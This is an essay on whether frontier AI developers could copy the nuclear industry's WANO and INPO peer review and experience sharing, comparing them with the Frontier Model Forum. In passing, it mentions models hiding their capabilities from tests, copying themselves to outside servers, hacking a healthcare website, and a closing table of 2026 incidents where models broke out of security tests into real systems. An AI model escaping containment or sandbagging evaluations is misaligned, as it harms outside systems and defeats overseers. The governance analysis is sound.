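# A WANO for AI: International Peer Review Among Frontier AI Developers

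## The nuclear operators' association and the proposals to copy it

The companies that run the world's nuclear power plants belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants, report the findings in confidence, and share records of faults and near misses so that other plants can avoid them. Several writers on AI governance want frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, to learn from this arrangement or build their own. These writers draw on both WANO and its American forerunner, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Unlike INPO, which works in one country alongside one regulator, WANO works across borders and has no single regulator behind it.

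### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. The Emirati nuclear company ENEC, in *Three Mile Island*, calls it the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear plants and says the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

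The other utilities still reacted quickly. INPO's leaders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants, that by April and May of 1979 many in the industry saw that they "had best establish a mechanism to help each other focus on safety". In October the government commission investigating the accident recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the industry's American trade association, NEI, the companies formed INPO within nine months of the accident. The utilities therefore came up with the idea for INPO themselves, though they did so while the government inquiry was under way.

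Senior people ran INPO from the start. The delegation to the NRC included INPO's president, Admiral E. P. Wilkinson, and two of its board members, the president of Southern California Edison and the chief executive of Northeast Utilities. An AI counterpart modelled on it would have the heads of the developers on its board rather than their policy staff. In 1985 INPO added a training academy, which reviews and accredits the utilities' training programmes for all key positions at each plant.

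INPO membership is voluntary, yet every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, as Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". A former NRC official, Scott Morris, said that the commission has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. Nieh has cited the industry's robust safety culture in defending a plan to reduce the NRC's own inspections, so a voluntary body meant to supplement the regulator becomes a reason for the regulator to inspect less. Anyone who wants an INPO for AI as an addition to law should expect the same argument.

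There is some evidence that INPO's work pays for itself. Camacho cites 1998 modelling by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Safety and revenue therefore largely go together for a utility, but this is much less obvious for a company racing to release a model.

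Newcomers have been harder to recruit. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, said it hoped to join, perhaps within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors. These firms are arguably more like AI developers than the utilities of 1979 were, because most have never built a reactor and none has yet seen how INPO can improve a plant's reliability.

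### Chernobyl and the Moscow meeting

INPO could do nothing about plants abroad. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. According to WANO, the accident ended any illusion among operators that they could work solely within their own companies or countries.

The operators met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to found the association. The organisers said that nearly all of the 150 bodies operating nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign the charter, the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that day. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," said Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator and WANO's first chairman. According to the same report, the association was meant to prevent accidents and to improve the industry's public image. The second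 purpose gives it a motive to keep bad news private.

Soviet and Western operators thus joined one body while the Berlin Wall was still standing, and at least one Western government had no hand in it. In Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the energy minister Michael Spicer answered a question about who had represented the department at the launch. Nobody had; WANO was independent of government, Spicer said, and welcome. For its methods the association leaned on the Americans: World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* traces many of its programmes to INPO. In 1992 an international team carried out the first WANO peer review, at the Paks plant in Hungary. (Peer review here means an inspection of one operator's practices by experienced staff of others. It has nothing to do with the refereeing of academic papers.)

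WANO now has more than 125 members, who operate more than 460 reactors. Joining is voluntary, yet Mitchell (2019), writing as WANO's chairman in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development*, reported that every commercial nuclear plant in the world belonged. WANO gives each member a peer review every four years. Its regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo carry out its policies and services together with a London office and a support centre in Shanghai. WANO has been working to turn the Shanghai centre into a fifth regional centre. The association is a non-profit. WANO's *London Office* lists 62 staff in London, and WANO's *Paris Centre* records growth from 40 employees in 2010 to 157 in December 2025. WANO attributes this growth to demand for more frequent reviews and for emergency preparedness.

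According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, each of the four regional centres supplies three members of the Governing Board: the chair of its own regional board, the chief executive of its largest member company, and one person nominated by the region. The association's chairperson, president and chief executive complete the board. These rules spread power across regions, so no country can run WANO by having the most reactors, though the largest member company in each region is sure of a seat. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, is a governor of the Atlanta centre. The Moscow centre's governors include the head of the Russian operator Rosenergoatom and the chairman of a Chinese operator, and the general manager of another Chinese company is a governor of the Tokyo centre.

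Members mostly join a centre based on geography, but they can switch. ChNPP, the enterprise that looks after the Chernobyl site, moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one.

The most encouraging part of WANO's record for cooperation between American and Chinese AI companies is probably that Russian and Western operators have stayed in the association through a war in which soldiers occupied a nuclear plant. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, Tom Mitchell, then leaving the chair after six years, said the organisation had "remained united". Staying united has limited what the association says in public. Its statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl (WANO, 2026) deplores the risk that "military activity" has posed to plants "in certain regions" without naming any state.

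WANO has changed most after accidents. When the Fukushima plant in Japan failed in 2011, the association set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries. Several of the commission's proposals aimed to strengthen WANO itself.

### WANO, the IAEA and the regulators

WANO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the national authorities that license reactors differ in who belongs to them, what they look for and what they can require, though people easily confuse them.

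| | WANO | IAEA | National regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to it | Companies that operate plants | States | Companies in one country |
| Basis | Voluntary membership | Statute and treaties | National law |
| What it checks | Safety, through visits by peers | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons; plant safety only on invitation | Compliance with safety rules |
| Last resort | Pressure from other members | Referral to the UN Security Council | Fines, or an order to shut down |

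The IAEA's page on operators' networks, *Operators*, describes WANO as having no regulatory role and no direct association with governments. *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, a speech the head of the IAEA gave to WANO's members at a general meeting in Paris in the mid-1990s, explains why the agency's founders gave it no right to inspect plants for safety. They assumed that every operator and government would want to avoid an accident, but governments were less sure that every state would always see an advantage in staying without nuclear weapons, so they created international inspectors to verify that states did.

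The same reasoning offers a rough test of which institution suits which AI danger. Some failures hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of a model or an AI agent breaking out of a test environment. A visit from experienced colleagues can help with these because the developer wants to know what is wrong. Other dangers come from things a company or state may well want, such as a lead in cyberattack capability. Friendly advice is of little use against those, and other parties would want verification by someone the developer cannot turn away. A WANO for AI would address the first kind of danger, and an IAEA for AI, if modeled closely on the original, would mainly address the second.

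Governments have since adopted a form of peer review too. After Chernobyl, they no longer trusted self-interest alone to keep reactors safe, and in 1994 they opened a Convention on Nuclear Safety for signature. It binds states to maintain a high level of safety, but it leaves responsibility with the state where the plant is located and does not make the IAEA a supervisor. States submit national reports, which other states then review. The IAEA's head attributed the choice of this method to WANO's success with peer review. In the nuclear field, "peer review" can therefore mean two rather different activities: governments reviewing one another's reports, or engineers visiting one another's plants. Proposals for a WANO for AI concern only the second.

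The two AI proposals also differ in what it would take to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the state-based approach. It combines national regulation with an international agency, a non-proliferation treaty on the nuclear pattern and a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. It answers the objection that nuclear power is a special case by arguing that other industries with dangerous uses operate under similar systems, and cites the rigorous inspections of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It also stresses scale: OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-2, and costs per training run are heading for billions of dollars. Projects of that size are hard to hide from inspectors. But governments would have to negotiate the treaties first. A handful of companies could found a WANO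 for AI by contract as soon as next month, but it would have no power to stop any of them from training a model.

### The proposals for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) of Oxford make the academic case for learning from the operators in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They drew four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which company consortia had been key to better safety. From these lessons they derived five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. Their evidence includes regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply AI firms' expertise and resources to emerging risks without burdening the firms excessively, and that such initiatives need closer scrutiny because governments and companies increasingly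 rely on them.

This programme would improve existing bodies, which is more modest than chartering a new one. Simpson and colleagues name two consortia. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading US developers founded in 2023 to work together on safety and security. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium grew out of a government institute and began in 2024 with more than 200 members. The Forum is much closer to WANO, since its members are the companies that would have to submit to each other's reviews. A developer seems unlikely to disclose a near miss to 200 organisations at a government's invitation.

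Another difficulty is that Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power because consortia had worked there. These cases can help explain how a voluntary body succeeds, but they can't be used to estimate how often one does. The comparison should also include industries where companies formed such a body and nothing improved. It is also hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's record is due to the operators' association, because after Three Mile Island the United States also changed emergency planning, operator training and control room design, while the NRC pressed for improvements.

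The Frontier Model Forum has itself made the comparison, citing aviation and nuclear energy in an issue brief on information sharing as industries that have worked out how to share safety information when uncertainty and stakes are high. It adds that AI safety is young enough for a suitable structure to be put in place from the outset, which Lord Marshall wished in 1989 that the utilities had done.

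Akhil Bhardwaj presented the idea to a general audience in October 2026 in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint for regulating themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but says the companies should not wait for it. Bhardwaj argues that the matter is urgent because AI firms have already lost control of models, including one that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

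The hostage image echoes Joseph Rees's phrase for American nuclear operators, which places Bhardwaj nearer to INPO than to WANO. In the nuclear version, one company's accident turns the public against all of them. Bhardwaj begins instead with competition, where a firm that pushes ahead recklessly makes others feel compelled to follow, and a firm that deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards makes the rest feel free to do the same. Nuclear utilities had little of this problem, since a careless plant in Ohio did not tempt a plant in France to be careless too. A peer review body could report the carelessness to its members, but it might not be able to remove the temptation to copy it.

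Other industries also offer models. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American Petroleum Institute set up a Center for Offshore Safety, in which third-party auditors assess companies' safety programmes. Airlines share safety data with the US aviation regulator. Cybersecurity firms tend to publish general advice openly and share operational detail only with smaller, trusted groups. This approach may suit AI well, because a competitor can also learn how to get a dangerous capability from a method for detecting it.

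None of this yet amounts to a constitution for a WANO for AI, and anyone drafting one will have to decide early on who the operators are. WANO's members run reactors. The companies that design and sell reactors are a separate group, and INPO has its own programme for them. A frontier developer that keeps its model on its own servers is both designer and operator, so peers could inspect both jobs in one visit. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is more like a vendor whose reactors anyone may copy and run. Peers could review how that developer trained and tested the model before release, but the people who run it afterwards would mostly be outside the association.

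## Confidential peer review: how it works and how it would work in an AI company

Peer reviews of nuclear plants show what a peer review of an AI developer's model testing would involve. A team of people who run reactors elsewhere spends two or three weeks at a plant, watches the work, and privately tells the chief executive what is wrong with it.

### A nuclear review from start to finish

WANO's peer reviews began with a voluntary pilot programme in 1991, and hosting them is now an obligation of membership. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant who had taken part in a review, described the process in *Nuclear Engineering International* in 2014. The team has a leader and up to 25 experienced staff from other operators, including, if possible, at least one from each regional centre. The leader must have reached roughly the rank of plant manager and have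 ten years in the industry. Reviewers need five years in the industry and a post such as shift manager or head of department. INPO, which runs WANO's Atlanta centre, gives a similar team size of 18 to 25 in its chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*.

About six months before the visit, the plant sends the review team its organisation charts, procedures, performance figures, analyses of past events and self-assessment. WANO also trains the reviewers in how to observe and interview.

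The team compares what it sees with a written standard. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists 50 objectives, seven of them for corporate headquarters, and most are quite general. One is that everybody at the organisation should make nuclear safety "the overriding priority". Each objective has more detailed criteria, but a plant can be excellent in an area without meeting all of them. Kovynev compared the document to a description of an ideal nuclear station.

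On site, reviewers work in pairs, each covering one area, such as maintenance or chemistry. They spend at least ten long working days watching people at work, interviewing them and reading records, and they watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies. The team meets daily to compare notes. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) reports that the other members challenge every observation with the question "so what".

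The team groups the remaining observations into "areas for improvement". Each describes how the plant falls short of the standard, with the supporting facts, possible consequences and likely causes. The report also lists strengths that other plants might copy. Senior managers at the plant first confirm that the facts are right. Then, at an exit meeting, the team presents the main findings directly to the company's chief executive, so that the person who controls the budget can't later deny knowing about them. A smaller team, often with some of the same people, usually returns two years later to see whether the fixes worked.

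WANO moved to its four-year interval after Fukushima. INPO adds a visit at the midpoint, so American plants host a team about every two years. The midpoint team can be as small as four people, but INPO sends a larger one if a plant is doing badly. New reactors also have a review before they first start up. According to WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), one purpose is to give the chief executive "an independent accurate picture of operational readiness". The head of an AI company might want a similar picture before employees start using a new model.

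Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists a dozen changes made after the accident, including the shorter interval, a review of every member's headquarters within six years, some attention to plant design, and a grading process. WANO's members had voted unanimously for the underlying recommendations, according to WANO (2015). The written standard took longer to update. Seven years after Fukushima had shown the need for guidelines on managing severe accidents, Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported that WANO would "soon" add them.

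### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

Only the host company and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Kovynev says this is because reviewers depend on what ordinary plant workers tell them, and workers would say less if their words might become public. Wahlström and colleagues compared WANO's reviews with the IAEA's own plant reviews, which have similar teams and structure. Governments arrange the IAEA reviews and the results often become public, which in practice tends to produce "a quite diplomatic report". This comparison is probably the best evidence that secrecy makes reviewers franker, but it is still a judgement, based on WANO's documents and talks with its staff. The three researchers did not compare the two kinds of report line by line.

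Confidentiality means that people living near a plant can't learn what the reviewers found, and outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed its problems. INPO has made some exceptions. If it learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it tells the managers, and if they don't report the violation, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it. NRC staff may also watch some evaluations if the member agrees, and the industry's mutual insurer receives the reports. An AI association would need at least the first exception. If reviewers discovered that a model had copied itself to an outside server and the company had told nobody, confidentiality should not prevent them from reporting it.

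### Do the reviews make plants safer?

American nuclear plants perform well by INPO's figures. The median plant can deliver more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. Unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade, though emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

It's much harder to say how much of this is due to peer review, since the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout and there are no unreviewed American plants to compare them with. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the plants' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO also collects the figures itself, and one of them, the fall in the number of plants in the lower assessment categories, depends on its own scores.

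INPO's visits on single problems are a little closer to a test of whether reviews work. Main generator failures that reduced plants' output doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began visits on generators in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. More than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 dealt with control room operators' basic skills, which also improved. But INPO chooses a problem when it is unusually bad, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway. The reviews may therefore have helped a great deal or only a little.

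Some problems persist after reviewers find them. Wahlström and colleagues reported that the same observations keep recurring, and WANO's staff confirmed this but had no clear answer to it. The findings may be too abstract to connect with daily work, or they may reflect dilemmas with no good solution. Some plants may have too much else to do.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the most uncomfortable case for INPO. In March 2002 the operator discovered that boric acid, leaking from cracked tubes, had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only the stainless steel liner. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, described it as the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC inspectors found evidence of the corrosion going back at least to 1998. The signs were clear. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor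 Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, boric acid and particles of corroded metal had been clogging filters, and acid deposits had built up on the lid.

If INPO kept to anything like its present two-year interval, its staff visited Davis-Besse while the corrosion was going on. Outsiders can't easily learn what they told the plant. The regulator did no better than the peer reviewers, and an NRC task force blamed Davis-Besse, the nuclear industry and the NRC itself for not reviewing relevant operating experience properly. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Rapid Regulator Response* that on the same day in April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers and reported how badly the corrosion had cut safety margins. A broad review can miss a hole in a particular piece of metal, so in 2003 INPO started a separate programme of visits to look for leaks and corrosion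 in reactor cooling systems.

Fukushima shows a different limit. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. The plant's sea defences were a matter of design, but WANO reviewed how people ran plants. A team could have found excellent maintenance and training there and still have had no reason to ask how high a wave the plant could withstand. Felgate's list of changes added "some aspects of design", but Kovynev still wrote in 2014 that WANO does not consult on design questions. Similarly, a team reviewing an AI company could confirm that it follows its testing procedure exactly, without asking whether the tests could catch a model that hides what it can do.

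### An illustration: three developers review a fourth

In a hypothetical review, developers A, B and C send staff to developer D, whose engineers are about to start using a new model as a coding agent inside the company. The reviewers examine how D tests such models and who approves them. Internal use is worth reviewing because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in arguing that auditors should examine whole companies.

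A team of ten would probably be enough. The leader has run a safety department at A. Four pairs take one area each: tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of AI agents, security, and the approval decision itself. The tenth member comes from outside AI, perhaps from an airline's safety department. Wahlström and colleagues suggested that WANO occasionally include someone from another industry too. Nobody on the team trains models or plans products in their normal job.

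The team brings a short list of objectives. One might require that staff outside the training team test every model before it gets access to the company's code, and that a named executive approve the access in writing. Another might require that any employee who finds a serious problem can delay approval. Where the four companies can't agree on an objective, the reviewers use D's own published safety policy.

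D gives the reviewers its test plans and raw results for its last five models, including the tests that went badly. It also gives them the approval memos, any written objections, the logs of when employees first used each model, and its monitoring alerts with notes on how staff responded. The reviewers sit in on an approval meeting and watch a drill, as a nuclear review team watches a crew in a simulator. D's security staff fake an alert that an agent has copied passwords, and the reviewers time how long the people on call take to cut off the agent's access.

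D keeps its model weights, training data, training methods, computing budget and product plans to itself. Reviewers read the records on D's laptops, in D's offices, and take no files home. INPO is dealing with a milder version of this problem. Place told Gallier that INPO is developing non-disclosure agreements with some designers of new reactors, who want to protect their intellectual property.

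For AI developers, though, the test results are a trade secret. They reveal how capable D's next model is, which may be what its rivals most want to know. D could show the scores only to the outsider and the association's permanent staff, and let the other reviewers see which tests it ran, in what order, and who read the results. That would protect D but keep the scores from the people best able to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

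A typical area for improvement might be that engineers began using three of the last five models before the testers had finished their reports. The likely cause is that managers set the start dates before testing began. A fault in a model could then have reached D's code before anyone had looked for it. The team explains this to D's chief executive in person and describes something D does well that A, B and C may want to copy. A few reviewers return after three months, or sooner if D has another major model ready.

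The weakest part of this plan is the standard, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough or which result should stop a company from using a model internally. Reviewers would have to rely on their own sense of good practice. WANO's reviewers also do this to some extent, and Wahlström and colleagues considered it a strength but also a weakness, because it makes it hard to define what counts as a finding. The problem could be worse at D, since a bad habit shared by all four companies would look normal to everyone involved in the review.

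Reviewers would also be scarce. INPO expected its 22 members to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, on top of roughly 305 permanent staff. An AI association would have far fewer sites to visit, but only a handful of companies to borrow reviewers from. WANO's minimum of five years' experience would rule out many candidates in AI, since ChatGPT had been public for only four years by November 2026. Most of those who qualify work for a competitor of the company under review. INPO acknowledges that some American utilities now compete too, but a reviewer who learns how another plant maintains its pumps can do little with that knowledge beyond improving pump maintenance at their own plant.

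A four-year review cycle would be too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. WANO has found this cycle too slow even for nuclear plants. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that WANO now also collects data every quarter from more than 400 reactors, tracking about 60 indicators, including whether maintenance backlogs are growing. An AI association could count monitoring alerts that nobody has read, or models that went into use before testing ended. Reviewers could then use visits to examine things that change slowly, such as whether a worried engineer can stop an approval in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix, with extra reviews after serious incidents or new releases.

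A pause required by law would also help. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. In 2003 a WANO review took about three weeks at the plant, including training, and another three to five weeks to write up. A review of that length would just fit within the wait if the team had prepared beforehand.

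### The nearest things that exist, and who should do the reviewing

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published what they found. This shows that competitors can cooperate on safety. But the exercise fell well short of a WANO review, because neither company sent a team to examine how the other made its decisions.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks from its models. Unlike a rival developer, METR sells no competing model. But a review of a report starts from what the company chose to write down, whereas a WANO team also watches the work itself.

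ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said his company would follow. An evaluator who is there every week could notice things that a company would tidy up before a scheduled visit, and would still be there when the next model arrived. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to think like them. By December Amodei had suggested that Congress consider making embedded evaluators and independent audits mandatory.

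Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for third-party audits, in which organisations that don't build frontier models use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A WANO review would not rank high on this scale. Kovynev says the plant's own staff usually supply most of the reviewers' answers, which works well if the plant wants to know its weaknesses and badly if it has something to hide.

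The case for peer reviewers is that they know the work. A reviewer may have tried the same fix at their own company and seen it fail, and that company also learns from the visit. WANO's reviewers are paid only their direct costs, whereas a commercial auditor may depend on fees from the company it is judging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such ties and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

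Outside auditors are better placed than peer reviewers to see secrets and to earn public trust. D can show an auditor its training methods and computing budget, which it could never show A. An auditor can also publish a summary, and the public has more reason to believe an auditor than A, B or C, which would all suffer if people lost confidence in D. The White House adviser David Sacks objects that rules like Amodei's impose fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones can't. Peer review would raise a related problem, because a small developer could hardly spare several senior people for weeks at a time.

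Outsiders should probably do the checking wherever the public has to rely on the answer, such as whether a model is safe enough to use. Peers are more useful where a company wants help, for instance with handling alerts or running drills. Outsiders and peers could also take part in the same visit. INPO's teams already combine permanent staff with people on loan from utilities, and an AI association could let its permanent staff handle the secrets while visiting engineers judge the daily work. The association could also accept an outside audit in place of one of its own reviews. WANO has a process for this and has counted INPO's reviews of company headquarters as equivalent to its own since February 2016, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*.

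## Sharing operating experience, and how the Frontier Model Forum compares

A WANO review team visits each plant every four years, but plants have small faults all the time. Between visits, operators learn from one another by sharing records of faults, near misses and good practice, known as operating experience. Six American AI companies have also shared safety information through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025, but they cover fewer subjects and have no duty to share anything.

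### How a fault at one plant reaches the others

Suppose a backup pump at a nuclear plant fails to start during a test. Staff write an event report on what happened, why, and what they have changed, and send it to WANO. WANO's analysts look for the underlying cause and check whether other plants have had similar trouble. One worn part may concern only that plant, but if five pumps failed after the same maintenance mistake, every plant needs to know.

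WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* lists several kinds of warning. Crews read short briefing sheets just before particular jobs, and managers get summaries of worrying trends. A Significant Event Report goes into more depth, and WANO expects other plants to study its lessons and act on any that apply. For the most important problems, WANO issues an SOER and expects every member to carry out the recommendations.

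WANO also helps members do this. Dixon explains in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris* that each SOER comes with training slides and how-to guides. Six months after publication, the Paris centre holds a workshop where one of the report's authors goes through the purpose of each recommendation. Workshops have covered the lessons of Fukushima and faults in which a plant loses part of its three-phase power supply. At a plant's next peer review, the team checks what the plant has done about each recommendation. Without this check, a plant could agree with the report and change nothing, and Davis-Besse showed that an industry can fail to use relevant experience it already has on file.

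WANO keeps its event reports on a members' website, so the best public figures come from a separate system that governments run through the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant* covers 258 event reports from 2012 to 2014, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) describes a later review of 246 events. One edition sorted its lessons into human performance, equipment, and management and oversight, according to a summary on PreventionWeb, a UN website about disaster risk. These are only selected events, and the NRC notes that national systems hold far more because their reporting threshold is lower.

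An AI association would also need a low reporting threshold, covering near misses as well as accidents. The international system received about 86 reports a year from an industry with more than 400 reactors. If six AI companies each reported as often as one reactor, they would submit roughly one report a year between them, too few to reveal a pattern.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, which lists its papers and news up to the summer of 2026, shows no new members since then. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director named the same six companies to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

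The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three jobs: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it doesn't lobby.

The Forum is small and funded by its members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Neither amount would cover the payroll of WANO's Paris centre alone. The Forum also manages the separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which is financed by the Forum's founders and several philanthropists and has awarded more than $9 million for research over two rounds.

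Each member has one official on the Frontier Model Forum's board, and most of these officials work on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. A head of policy can approve a paper on good testing but probably can't stop a test, whereas the utility heads on INPO's early board could order changes at their own plants. The Forum's *Our purpose*, from the 2023 launch, also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board.

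Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to provide evidence that it can build or deploy frontier models and that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's deployment. The company must also publish its guidelines for managing risks and support the Forum financially for at least three years. These entry requirements are reasonable, but they don't include later visits to check whether the safety reviews still work.

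The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Under it, they share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards), threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Only member companies could take part at first.

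In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that the agreement was working. It said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could have either harmless or dangerous uses. But the update doesn't give the number of reports exchanged or describe any problem that one company fixed because of another's warning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had called the details of the agreement's use "unclear", and they mostly remain so.

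The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) defines three separate activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps companies prevent trouble. Incident reporting is a formal notice to the authorities after a specific event, usually because the law requires one. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The Forum wants to keep these separate because companies will share less if telling another company could trigger a legal duty to tell a regulator. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, so a company may not use a rival's warning just to build a better product.

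The distinction is sensible, though WANO's system doesn't fit either side. As in the Forum's information sharing, WANO's members report confidentially to one another, but the association expects them to report and then checks that they act. In slides for a government workshop two days after the brief, the Forum noted that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It could stay out of legally required reporting and still ask its members to promise one another to report certain events.

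The Forum has shown no sign of moving towards reviews of its members. It published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, but its list of work includes no peer review programme. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the Forum's latest project, a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. A scale like this would be useful for event reports too, since six companies, each with its own idea of "serious", will report different things.

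Three of the Forum's founders are planning a separate body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch a standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of the year or in early 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), and is modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates American brokers. The three companies may not see the Forum as the place for stricter rules.

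| | WANO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Operators of every commercial nuclear plant, in rival states | Six American companies |
| Duty to report | WANO expects members to report events | None; sharing is voluntary |
| Site reviews | Every four years | None |
| Follow-up | Review teams check each SOER recommendation | No published check |
| Standards | 50 written objectives, which reviewers apply | Advisory papers and a draft scale for jailbreaks |
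| Publicity | Reviews and event reports stay private | Guidance is public; shared information stays private |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other members | None announced |

### Could event reports have prevented the 2026 test incidents?

Between July and September 2026, four of the Forum's six members disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a practice target, and the developer removes some of the usual safeguards to find out what the model can do.

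| Developer | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, then three more incidents from April | 30 July; the January incident in September | A test environment had a connection by mistake |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | A test environment had a connection by mistake |
| OpenAI | By mid-July 2026 | 21 July | The models exploited an unknown software flaw |
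| Meta | Before August 2026 | 5 August | A test environment had a connection by mistake |

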